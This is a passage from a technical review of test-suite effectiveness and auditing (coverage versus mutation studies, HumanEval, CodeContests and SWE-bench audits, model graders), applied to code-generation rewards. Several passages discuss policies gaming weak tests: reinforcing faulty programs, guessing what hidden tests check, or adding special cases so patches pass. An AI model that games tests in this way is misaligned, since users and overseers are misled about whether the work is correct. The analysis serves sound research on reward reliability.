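Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested this on five open-source Java systems of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. For each system, they randomly drew 1,000 suites of 3 tests from the developers' own tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, up to suites of 3,000 tests where the system had enough, for a total of 31,000 suites across the five systems. They used *mutants*, the artificially altered copies of a program behind a mutation score, as faults. They assumed that any mutant the complete developer suite missed was equivalent to the original program and dropped it, which removed up to 35% of a system's mutants.

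Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the correlation between coverage and mutant detection with Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 to 1. For two suites picked at random, τ is roughly the probability that the one with higher coverage detects more mutants, minus the probability that it detects fewer. They call a correlation below 0.4 low, one from 0.4 to 0.7 moderate, and one above 0.7 high.

The correlation (τ) between statement coverage and the share of mutants detected was between 0.81 and 0.95 when suite size was ignored. But bigger suites have more coverage and also detect more mutants, so Inozemtseva and Holmes repeated the comparison among suites of equal size. The correlation always fell. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Inozemtseva and Holmes describe the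 remaining correlation as low to moderate overall.

Part of the remaining correlation is built into the measure. A suite can't detect a mutant on a line it never runs, so coverage limits the share of all mutants it can detect. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore also computed a normalised score, the share detected among the mutants the suite reaches. This removes the first of the four steps, and with size fixed, the normalised score's correlation with coverage was generally low. For the database HSQLDB, the correlation was negative (−0.35) even without controlling for size, because the suites with higher coverage contained tests that ran a lot of code but detected few of the mutants in it. Stricter kinds of coverage made little difference, since they ranked the suites almost identically.

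*Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014), presented at the same conference, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared projects with one another, using one suite for each. Of 1,254 Java projects on GitHub, 729 had tests, and the study used the 232 for which its tools could measure both statement coverage and mutation score. Statement coverage accounted for 94% of the variation in mutation score ($R^2 = 0.94$), and τ was 0.82. For suites from Randoop, a tool that generates tests at random and builds on the ones that run, $R^2$ was 0.72 and τ was 0.54.

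The $R^2$ of 94% probably overstates the fit. Gopinath and colleagues forced their fitted line through zero, which is reasonable because a suite with no coverage detects nothing. But statistical software then normally measures variation from zero instead of from the average, which makes $R^2$ larger. Kendall's τ of 0.82 is the safer figure because it doesn't depend on the fitted line, and it is still high.

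The two studies are compatible. Coverage on GitHub ranges from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, and a project whose tests execute 5% of its code is bound to miss most mutants. Random suites of the same size for the same program presumably differ much less in coverage. Gopinath and colleagues make a similar distinction between researchers, who usually want to know which of several suites for one program is best, and a developer, who has a single suite and wants to know whether it needs more work. Coverage seems much more useful for the developer's question.

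Gopinath and colleagues disagree more directly with Inozemtseva and Holmes about size. In Gopinath and colleagues' regression, adding project size or suite size to statement coverage did not improve the prediction of mutation score. Inozemtseva and Holmes reply that this may be an artefact, because a regression can't reliably separate the effects of two predictors that rise and fall together.

### Real faults and the dispute over suite size

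Both studies used mutants, so their results depend on mutants behaving like real bugs. Researchers check this with Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source Java projects that pairs each buggy version with its fix. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, studied 357 real faults in five programs and found that mutant detection correlates with real fault detection, independently of coverage. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), who review the dispute in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, report that this correlation was moderate to strong and higher than the correlation for statement coverage.

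Papadakis and colleagues (2018) studied 231 faults from the same collection and reached a different conclusion. As Chen and colleagues describe the study, Papadakis's team pooled the developers' tests for each fault with tests from two automatic generators, then drew 10,000 random suites at each of 20 sizes, up to half the pool. Mutation score and fault detection correlated moderately to strongly across suites of different sizes, but only negligibly to weakly among suites of the same size. The team concluded that size is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes both measures rise together. On this account, bigger suites detect more mutants and more real faults simply because they contain more tests.

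Chen and colleagues think this is a mistake. The eight of them include researchers from the other three studies in the dispute, Holmes among them. Part of their argument is that developers write tests to exercise a feature or expose a bug, not to reach a certain number. If a developer who aims for coverage ends up with more tests and also finds more faults, then size is a by-product. A correlation that shrinks when size is fixed is consistent with size being either a by-product or a confounder, so it can't show which is right. The number of tests is also somewhat arbitrary, since a developer can merge several tests into one or split one into several without changing what they check.

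The other part is statistical. A suite either detects a given fault or it doesn't, and a yes-or-no outcome can't correlate perfectly with a score that varies continuously. If a share $p$ of the suites detect the fault and the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is

$$r_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\,p(1-p)}}\;e^{-z_{1-p}^2/2}$$

where $z_{1-p}$ is the point on the standard normal curve with a share $1-p$ of the distribution below it. The maximum is 0.80 when half the suites detect the fault. It drops to 0.58 when 10% or 90% of them do, and it approaches zero at either extreme.

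Fixing the size pushes $p$ towards those extremes. If $K$ of the $N$ tests in the pool detect the fault, a random suite of $n$ tests contains at least one of them with probability

$$p = 1 - \binom{N-K}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

Of the 6,068 tests in the pool, 23 detect a fault called Closure-100. A random tenth of the pool has a 91% chance of including at least one of them, which caps the correlation between coverage and detection at 0.56. Chen and colleagues observed a correlation of 0.31 at that suite size, which is weak by the usual scale but more than half the maximum possible.

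Their four worked examples show how much the result depends on the pool. The figures are correlations between mutation score and fault detection.

| Fault | Tests that detect it | Size fixed at 5% of pool | Fixed at 10% | Fixed at 20% | Random size, 0–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart-24 | 1,998 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Math-6 | 152 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Closure-100 | 23 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
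| Lang-51 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

The zeros for Chart-24 occur because practically every random suite at those sizes detects the fault, which leaves no difference between suites to predict. They don't show that mutation score is a bad predictor. Lang-51 is harder to reconcile with the confounder theory. If size were producing the correlation, holding size fixed should weaken the correlation for every fault, but for Lang-51 it becomes stronger. These four cases aren't unusual, since $p$ was below 0.1 or above 0.9 for most faults at 11 of the 20 sizes that Papadakis and colleagues used.

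This is a strong objection to the 2018 study. It is weaker against Inozemtseva and Holmes, because they measured the share of mutants detected rather than a yes-or-no outcome, so the formula for the maximum doesn't apply. The points about cause and about random suites being unlike anything a developer would write still apply to them. The drop to zero they found for Joda Time may only mean that random suites of equal size had nearly equal coverage, though nobody seems to have shown that.

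Chen and colleagues also offer a way to compare measures without fixing the size in advance. They imitate a tester who works towards a goal:

1. Take the developers' tests for a fault in random order.
2. Keep a test only if it adds something, meaning a newly covered piece of code in one version of the experiment and a newly detected mutant in the other.
3. After each addition, record the number of tests and whether the suite detects the real fault.
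4. Stop when no goals remain, and repeat the whole procedure 100 times for each of the 231 faults.

For comparison, they compute the chance that a random suite of the same size detects the fault, using the formula for $p$ above.

At equal size, suites chosen for coverage detected the real fault at least as well on average as suites chosen for mutants, and both did better than random ones. But once a suite reaches every line, coverage gives no reason to prefer one further test over another, while many mutants are still undetected. To see whether targeting those mutants helps beyond making the suite larger, Chen and colleagues tried two ways of adding tests. One collected a second set of tests with full coverage, then a third. The other switched to choosing tests that detected more mutants, and this gave the highest fault detection rate at every size. They also removed tests from suites that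 detected the fault. Most suites still detected it when the mutation score was preserved, but suites reduced to preserve only coverage lost a substantial part of their ability to detect faults.

The difference is partly explained by *probabilistic coupling*, the probability that a test detects the real fault, given that it meets a particular goal. For the last-position fault, the goal of running `pos = i` has low coupling, because most lists that contain a match contain only one. The goal of detecting a mutant that searches the list backwards has a coupling of 1, because only a list with two matches can detect that mutant. Across the 231 faults, the coupling of the best-coupled goal for each fault was a good approximation of how often suites that met all the goals detected that fault.

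### Defects in an industrial product

*On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (Gren and Antinyan, 2019) examines how many defects get past the tests while a product is being developed, which none of the studies above shows. The product was a telecommunications system of more than two million lines, with about 150 engineers. The company let developers and architects decide how much to test, so some files had complete coverage and others had none. Gren and Antinyan took 680 files whose coverage stayed at either 0% or 100% for a year, and counted the defects that unit testing missed and that turned up in integration tests, in system tests or with customers trying small test releases.

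The correlation between coverage and defects was −0.17 for statement coverage and −0.19 for branch coverage. Under the standard definition of this statistic, the first figure means that if we randomly pair covered files with uncovered ones, the share of pairs in which the covered file has fewer defects is 17 percentage points larger than the share in which it has more. That is a small effect for the largest possible difference in coverage, and several files with 100% coverage had multiple defects.

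The study does not control for file size or complexity. If developers had tested their riskiest files most, the benefit of testing would look smaller than it is. Gren and Antinyan asked about this possibility in three meetings with 10 to 14 designers each and found no sign of it; the amount of testing seemed to depend on each developer's convictions. They assume that complex and simple files are evenly spread between the two groups. They also cite a 2009 study in which Mockus and colleagues controlled for size and amount of change in two large industrial products and found little or no correlation between coverage and later defects.

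### Tests that language models write

People wrote most of the tests in these studies, and search tools generated the rest. Language models now write many tests, usually after reading the code they test. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeats the work of Inozemtseva and Holmes and of Papadakis and colleagues for such tests.

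The study used 318 buggy methods from all 17 projects in the current version of Defects4J. Each method, with some of the surrounding code, was given to 11 models from six developers, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Two of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one suite from the buggy version of each method and another from the fixed version. This produced 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests. A suite counted as detecting the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

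Zhao, Zhou and Cohen calculated the correlations in three ways. For the within-model view they took one model's suites, repeatedly drew 100 methods at random, and compared average coverage with the share of bugs detected across 1,000 such draws. The pooled view did the same with the suites of all models mixed together. The across-model view reduced each setting to one average coverage and one detection rate, which left 13 points. These are the Pearson correlations with bug detection:

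| Measure | Within a model | Pooled | Across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | typically below 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Branch coverage | typically below 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Modified condition coverage | typically below 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Mutation score | weak | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Any coverage, tests written from buggy code | weak | weak | weak |

"Weak" means below 0.4. Modified condition coverage is a strict form of coverage that requires every combination of the conditions in a decision. In every row except the last, the models had read the fixed code.

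The within-model figures come closest to a test of the mechanism because they hold the test writer constant. Averaging over random draws doesn't change the underlying correlation, so a figure below 0.2 is about what one would get by comparing individual methods. The methods a model covers well are therefore hardly more likely to have their bug detected. Some of the weakness may come from the limit on the correlation that Chen and colleagues describe, which arises because each bug is either detected or not. But that limit is still 0.58 when only one bug in ten is detected, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

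The strong correlation across models (0.86) is less solid than it looks. With 13 points, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.96, and the points aren't independent because some are the same model in two modes. The correlation is also the highest of six coefficients. It fell to 0.54 when Zhao, Zhou and Cohen pooled the branches of all methods instead of averaging over methods, which gave long methods more weight. But it stayed at 0.86 when they cut every suite to 5 or 10 tests, and was 0.68 with 3 tests. More capable models plausibly write tests that reach more code and also write better assertions. Coverage would then be a sign of the model's ability, and raising it by other means wouldn't necessarily find more bugs.

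Suite size mattered much less than in the earlier studies. Its correlation with bug detection was weak within models, and the correlation across models, about 0.4, wasn't statistically significant. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen attribute this to how the suites were created. A model writes about as many tests as a method seems to need, typically around ten, so a longer suite often means a more complicated method. But when a suite is drawn at random from a pool of tests for a whole project, each extra test runs code that the others don't. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that size mattered in the earlier studies largely because of the sampling.

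When the models had read the buggy code, coverage told a developer almost nothing about whether the suite would detect the bug. An example from Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, shows one reason. The method `StringUtils.equals` should compare two pieces of text by their contents, whatever Java type holds them. The buggy version hands the comparison to `String.equals`, which returns false whenever the other object isn't a `String`. It therefore treats the string "abc" and a `StringBuilder` containing "abc" as different. One model, given the same instructions both times, wrote a test of exactly this case for each version:

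| Assertion about `equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc"))` | Model had read | On buggy code | On fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assertTrue` | fixed code | fails | passes |
| `assertFalse` | buggy code | passes | fails |

Both tests make the same call, so their coverage is identical. On the buggy code, both reach the fault and produce a wrong output. They differ only in the oracle. The model that was given the buggy code used that code's behaviour as the specification, and wrote an assertion that passes with the bug and would fail if the bug were fixed. Increasing coverage would not help here, and might add more assertions of this kind.

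Models don't always copy a bug from the code into their tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen cite earlier experiments in which models wrote some tests that exposed the bug after reading buggy code, though far fewer than after reading the fixed version. They also cite experiments in which documentation helped models infer what the code should do. Mutation scores are no use in this setting because mutation testing starts from a suite that passes on the existing code, and that requirement would exclude the tests that expose the bug.

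The models date from 2025, the methods are all Java, and the prompt was always the same, so the exact coefficients may not carry over to current models. The developers' own tests for these bugs may have been in the training data, but a model reproducing them would have written nearly the same tests for both versions of a method, and the tests differed substantially.

### Which of these settings resembles training

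None of these studies used its tests as a reward, so applying their findings to reinforcement learning is an inference. Whether coverage predicts the bugs a suite finds probably depends on what the test writer had seen.

If a person or a model writes the suite from a correct reference solution, the closest match is the setting with fixed code. Average branch coverage or mutation score can then give some guidance on which model should write the tests. For deciding which of 10,000 tasks have trustworthy suites, the within-model figures are the relevant ones, because all the suites may come from one writer. A filter that kept only tasks with high coverage would do little to separate suites that find bugs from suites that don't.

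If a model writes the tests after reading the policy's own program, the setting with buggy code is more relevant, because most of those programs are wrong on a hard task. A suite containing the `assertFalse` test would reject every correct version of `StringUtils.equals` and could still accept the faulty one. In the earlier analysis's terms, $\beta$ is 1 and $J$ equals $-\alpha$, so training on that task would push the policy towards the bug. Writing the tests from the task description alone avoids this error, although the model may still misunderstand the description.

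Coverage is a worse guide in training than in any of these studies, because it depends on both the suite and the program, and the policy writes a new program at every attempt. When coverage is measured on the policy's programs, it can be complete for a program that doesn't do its task. For example, a single test covers every statement in the one-line `find` that returns `min(len(a), 1)`. A developer can measure coverage on a reference solution instead, but can't tell from the result which cases the policy's program handles differently.

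The suites that Zhao, Zhou and Cohen evaluated also played no part in selecting the bugs. In training, however, the optimiser reinforces the faulty programs that the reward suite misses. A detection rate measured on other bugs is therefore likely to overstate how many the suite detects by the end of a run. The problem could be worse if coverage is the reward, as in some experiments that train models to write tests, because a test can execute every line of a program without checking the result.

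## Audits of test suites

To audit a test suite, researchers rejudge programs it has already scored, using a more reliable method such as many more tests, the verdict of the contest site that set the problem, or review by engineers. The *true-negative rate* is the share of wrong programs that the suite rejects, or $1-\alpha$ in the notation used above. The *true-positive rate* is the share of right programs that it accepts, or $1-\beta$. Some audits instead report the share of accepted programs that are wrong. That figure also depends on how many wrong programs the model writes, so it can't be used in place of $\alpha$.

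A test suite can misjudge a program because it tries too few inputs, because its oracle is wrong or tied to one implementation, or because no test checks one of the task's requirements. The problems an audit finds depend heavily on its sample. Researchers who re-examine accepted programs find false positives, while those who study tasks that models keep failing mostly find false negatives.

### Too few inputs

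HumanEval's 164 tasks originally had an average of 9.6 tests each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) raised the average to 764 with a tool called EvalPlus. For each task, ChatGPT read a reference solution and wrote about 30 inputs. The tool then altered these inputs, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce up to 1,000 more. A program passed if its outputs matched those of a reference solution that the researchers had rewritten and checked.

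Almost all of the 26 models' scores fell. The table shows four of the models, each scored on one program per task. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores, assuming that a program that passes every test is correct.

| Model | Passed original tests | Passed all tests | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong programs that were accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 14% | 51% |
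| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 13% | 27% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 85 | 70 | 18% | 16% |
| CodeGen-16B | 54 | 44 | 19% | 8% |

Only 8% of CodeGen's wrong programs passed the original tests, compared with 51% of GPT-4's. Presumably a weak model makes mostly crude mistakes that nearly any test catches, while a strong model makes fewer, subtler ones. A suite's false-positive rate can therefore rise as a policy improves, even if the policy never learns to exploit the tests.

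ChatGPT wrote a program that was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. Its last step put them into a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The result happened to come out sorted on HumanEval's inputs, but not when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

In programming contests, a program also has to be fast enough, so the size and shape of the inputs matter. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task that asks for the sum of the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks from each node to the root. It finishes in time on a random tree, where the paths are short, but on a single long chain of $n$ nodes it needs roughly $n^2$ steps and exceeds the time limit. A generator of random trees would almost never produce such a chain.

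An audit that ignores slow programs can make a test suite look better than it is. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) introduced CodeContests, a dataset of contest problems, and estimated that extra tests and filtering had cut its false positive rate from 62% to 4%. But according to He and colleagues, 46% of the programs that pass CodeContests' tests compute the right answers too slowly to pass the official tests, so the 4% evidently excludes slow programs.

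To evaluate their test suites, He and colleagues submitted programs to the original contest sites and treated the verdicts as the truth. The sites are too slow to provide rewards during training, but they can grade a sample. The researchers built the suites by asking a language model to imagine flawed solutions to each problem and write generators for inputs that would make them fail. Compared with existing suites, these raised the share of accepted programs that were correct by about 11 percentage points on average, and by up to 40 points on harder problems. The true-positive rate, the share of correct programs that were accepted, also rose by about 11 points. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports a true-negative rate of 81.5% for the original CodeContests tests, which means they accept 18.5% of wrong programs.

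Much recent work uses tasks from real software projects. SWE-bench is a benchmark built from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives an issue report and must write a *patch*, a change to the project's code. Hidden tests check that the issue is gone and that other features still work. The developers' own fix, called the *gold patch*, serves as the reference. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that software engineers screened for fairness.

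In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) re-tested patches from the public SWE-bench leaderboards that had passed the original tests. GPT-4o wrote additional tests, and whenever an agent's patch and the gold patch behaved differently, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been inadequate. They found weak tests for 23 of the 300 Lite tasks and 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. Of the accepted patches for those tasks, 28.4% in Lite (170 of 599) and 15.7% in Verified (92 of 584) were wrong. The rate across all tasks in each benchmark is lower.

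One such task, from the plotting library seaborn, required a curve-fitting function that tolerates missing data. The original test had values missing from both `x` and `y`. An agent's patch dropped the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the remaining lists differed in length. The patch passed the test, but it fails when only `x` has missing values.

Some false positives came from the software around the tests. SWE-bench reads the results from a text log, and its parser misread test names that ran over two lines. When Yu and colleagues corrected the parser, 64 accepted patches in Lite and 79 in Verified turned out to be wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so a patch can break tests in other files and still pass. The paper concludes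 that this inflates scores significantly. It also introduces PatchDiff, a tool that searches for tests on which a patch and the gold patch behave differently. A difference is evidence of an error but doesn't prove one, because an issue may permit more than one behaviour.

A more aggressive search rejects many more patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that writes tests for the code a gold patch affects, then creates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests and adds tests that reject them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), which compares several such audits, reports that on Verified the strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%. This figure is a false-positive rate among accepted patches only to the extent that the new tests are correct.

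If a test suite has too few inputs, a program that handles a missing value or a long chain earns the same reward as one that doesn't, so training may favor whichever version the policy already writes more often.

### Oracles that reject right programs

Liu and colleagues rewrote HumanEval's reference solutions after finding 18 defects in them, affecting 11% of the tasks. Ten solutions had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of the faulty solutions, which checks whether a date is valid, lacks a pair of brackets. Since Python evaluates `and` before `or`, it rejects the 31st of every month, including 12-31-1999. None of the original tests revealed this. If a developer had generated new tests by running that solution, a test for 31 December would have had the wrong expected answer, and correct programs would have failed it.

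The tests in CodeContests often reject correct programs. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 100 accepted and 100 rejected human submissions for each of 10,166 problems, 1.72 million in total, and compared the recorded verdicts with the results of the CodeContests tests. For more than 4,000 problems, the tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions.

CodeContests' creators generated many test inputs by mutating existing ones, and a mutated input can break the rules of its problem. For example, a problem may ask for an order in which to do a set of tasks, where some tasks depend on others. If a mutation makes two tasks depend on each other, no valid order exists, and a correct program may crash or print something meaningless. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests obeyed their problem's rules. *CodeHacker* (2026) reports a similar share, 71%,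 on a sample of 2,000 problems.

The other reason is that many problems have several right answers, but CodeContests compares a program's output with a single stored one. Such problems need a *checker*, a small program that decides whether an answer is valid. In the dataset that He and colleagues built, 25.4% of the problems need one.

On the 4,000 faulty problems, the tests also accepted at most 10% of the wrong programs, so $J$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and its sign is uncertain. In most groups of attempts, every attempt would fail, leaving the policy unchanged. The main effect would be wasted computation, though the occasional attempt that passes could make the policy better or worse.

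The best evidence on false negatives in repository tasks comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which reviews 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers judged that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the sample was chosen from tasks that models often failed. The minimum rate for all 500 tasks is about 16%, which assumes that none of the other 362 has such a flaw.

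In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforce details of one implementation. One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, include type hints in its diagrams. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the developers created for their own fix and that the task description doesn't mention. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests check functionality that the description leaves out. In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the developers had fixed three issues in one change, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one. OpenAI had three experts review each task to remove these kinds of flaw when it created Verified in 2024.

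OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set). A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

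"Broken" tasks here include those whose tests accept wrong solutions as well as those whose tests reject correct ones. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the public tasks, and the agents did for 4.1%. The other categories were overly strict tests, task descriptions that omit requirements the tests enforce, and task descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best model passes 80.3% of the public tasks, or 587. By the engineers' count, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, it must have passed at least 56. Some of these passes are due to weak tests, but models can also guess or remember what the tests require. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`,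 which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, a web framework.

If the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation` and only one of eight patches contains it, only that patch earns the reward, even if others solve the issue equally well. Training would then reinforce remembering the original project or guessing what the tests check. In the sympy task, it would reinforce making fixes that nobody requested. These are inferences from the update rule, since neither audit involved training.

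### Requirements that no test expresses

A project's maintainers may reject a patch even if it passes good tests. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how often this happens. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing who or what had written each patch.

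The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches, which the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below benchmark scores on average, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Each project had only one or two reviewers, so part of this variation may reflect how strict each reviewer was.

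The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, and some broke other code. These are ordinary false positives that better tests might have caught. The maintainers rejected most of the rest for poor code quality, such as verbosity or ignoring the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tasks than its predecessor but also had more patches rejected because they didn't work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

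The comparison disadvantages the models by giving each a single attempt, whereas a human developer would revise a patch after review. But it also favors them, because METR told the maintainers to ignore a lack of tests, though they would normally ask for them. Newer models may do better.

METR also had maintainers look at 31 patches that had failed the tests, and they found valid ones for only one of 27 issues. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's finding may arise because METR's sample was small enough to be compatible with a true rate of up to 19%, and because OpenAI deliberately examined tasks that models failed.

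Maintainers also approve faulty patches. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines performance fixes by coding agents. Of 30 fixes that maintainers had merged, nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower, and nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests don't cover. Most of the merged tests also pass on the unfixed code, so they can't show that the fix did anything. METR's acceptance rates therefore measure what reviewers approve, and some of the approved patches probably have faults too.

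If no test checks a requirement, such as tidy code, the reward does not directly encourage it. Training can still change the policy's style. If adding special cases makes a patch slightly more likely to pass, a policy would presumably learn to add them everywhere, including where they only make the code harder to maintain.

### What more tests can repair

When a program has to pass every test, adding a test can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse. More tests can therefore raise the true-negative rate and lower the true-positive rate. If each test independently has a 0.5% chance of wrongly rejecting a given correct program, a suite of 10 tests rejects the program about 5% of the time, and a suite of 100 rejects it about 39% of the time.

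The contest datasets show this trade-off. Wang and colleagues had replaced CodeContests' tests with ones from generator programs, which a developer can run repeatedly to get more inputs. *CodeContests-O* reports that running them three to five times raised the true-negative rate to 89.4% but lowered the true-positive rate. Its own method, which discards poor tests and adds harder ones in rounds, reached a true-negative rate of 90.9% and a true-positive rate of 89.4%, for a $J$ of 0.80. Wang and colleagues instead counted the problems on which both rates were at least 90%, and found that repetition kept increasing this number as the average suite grew from 25 tests to 98.

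The quality of the tests mattered more than their number. With 25 tests per problem, the new dataset had over 80% more problems that met this standard than CodeContests had with 101. A program had confirmed that each new input followed the problem's rules, and problems with several right answers had checkers.

Liu and colleagues found something similar when they cut their 764 tests per HumanEval task to 16. GPT-4 scored 78.0% with the small suite and 76.2% with the full one, so the 16 tests caught most of what the 764 did. The score depended heavily on how the tests were selected. Tests chosen to preserve branch coverage gave a score of 86.0%, close to the 88.4% on HumanEval's original tests, while tests chosen because they had caught other models' wrong programs gave 78.7%. Models' actual mistakes seem to be a better guide to choosing useful tests than the structure of the reference solution.

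*AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, reports true-positive and true-negative rates of 100% after experts added tests by hand. But these rates apply to the solutions collected for the benchmark, not to the new programs that a policy writes in training.

New tests can also introduce the flaws that OpenAI found. *SWE-ABS* inspected all 500 Verified tasks before reporting its results and, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, found that 53 had new tests tied to particular behaviour of the gold patch. It revised or removed those tests. To repair a suite that rejects correct programs, a developer has to delete the faulty test, replace a stored answer with a checker, or state the required name in the task description.

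Tests can check for some of the problems the maintainers objected to. A time limit on large inputs catches slow code, and running a project's whole test suite catches more of the damage to other features. But a confusing variable name or an unnecessary layer of code doesn't change what a program returns, so a test that only runs the program can't detect it. A person or another model has to read the code.

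## How accurately models grade code

Researchers measure how accurate model graders are by comparing their verdicts with execution results or with people's choices.

### Scoring one program and choosing between two

In *pointwise* grading, the grader gets one program and labels it right or wrong. In *pairwise* grading, it gets two programs for the same task and picks the better one. Pairwise grading is usually easier because the differences between the programs point to the likely fault, and because the grader doesn't need a threshold for correctness. A grader whose threshold is so strict that it labels nearly every program wrong can therefore still be good at picking the better of two.

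GRPO compares each program's score with the scores of others in its group, so numerical scores that are all too low do no harm if they rank the programs correctly. But a grader that fails every program in a group gives the policy no training signal.

A grader's accuracy, like a test suite's, depends on which wrong programs it is given. Suppose a grader catches 95% of crude failures and 40% of near-misses. If four in five wrong programs are crude failures, it catches 84% of them overall. If the policy improves until four in five of its wrong programs are near-misses, the same grader catches only 51%.

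In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained graders of three sizes to pick the only solution that passes every test from a list of two to five contest solutions. Guessing would succeed on about 32% of the lists.

| Grader's parameters | Wrong programs pass at most half the tests | Wrong programs pass 70–90% of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 49.6% | 40.7% |
| 7 billion | 74.8% | 53.1% |
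| 14 billion | 88.0% | 66.8% |

The graders had trained only on the easier lists, which may explain part of the drop. Nearly correct programs seem to be harder for a grader to judge than programs written by a model stronger than the grader. When larger models wrote the programs but the wrong ones still failed at least half the tests, the largest grader's accuracy fell only to 83.7%.

### Verdicts on single programs

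*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 models to review hardware designs written in Verilog. Each of the 114 designs had a correct and an incorrect version, which Mahmud confirmed by simulation, and the models saw one version at a time. The table shows five of the models, with $J$ calculated from the two error rates.

| Model | Wrong designs accepted ($\alpha$) | Right designs rejected ($\beta$) | $J$ |
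|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 0.32 |

Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the incorrect designs, but some rejected more than half of the correct ones. They misapplied rules of the language, invented requirements missing from the specification, or objected to valid constructs. According to Mahmud, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models also systematically reject correct Python.

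The low rate of missed bugs may not carry over to stronger policies. Most of the bugs came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of open models, and could be easier to spot than a current model's mistakes. Testing on artificial faults (mutants) would have made the graders look even better. On 42 designs that had both kinds of fault, the 12 models together missed the real bug 28 times out of 504 and the mutant 9 times out of 504.

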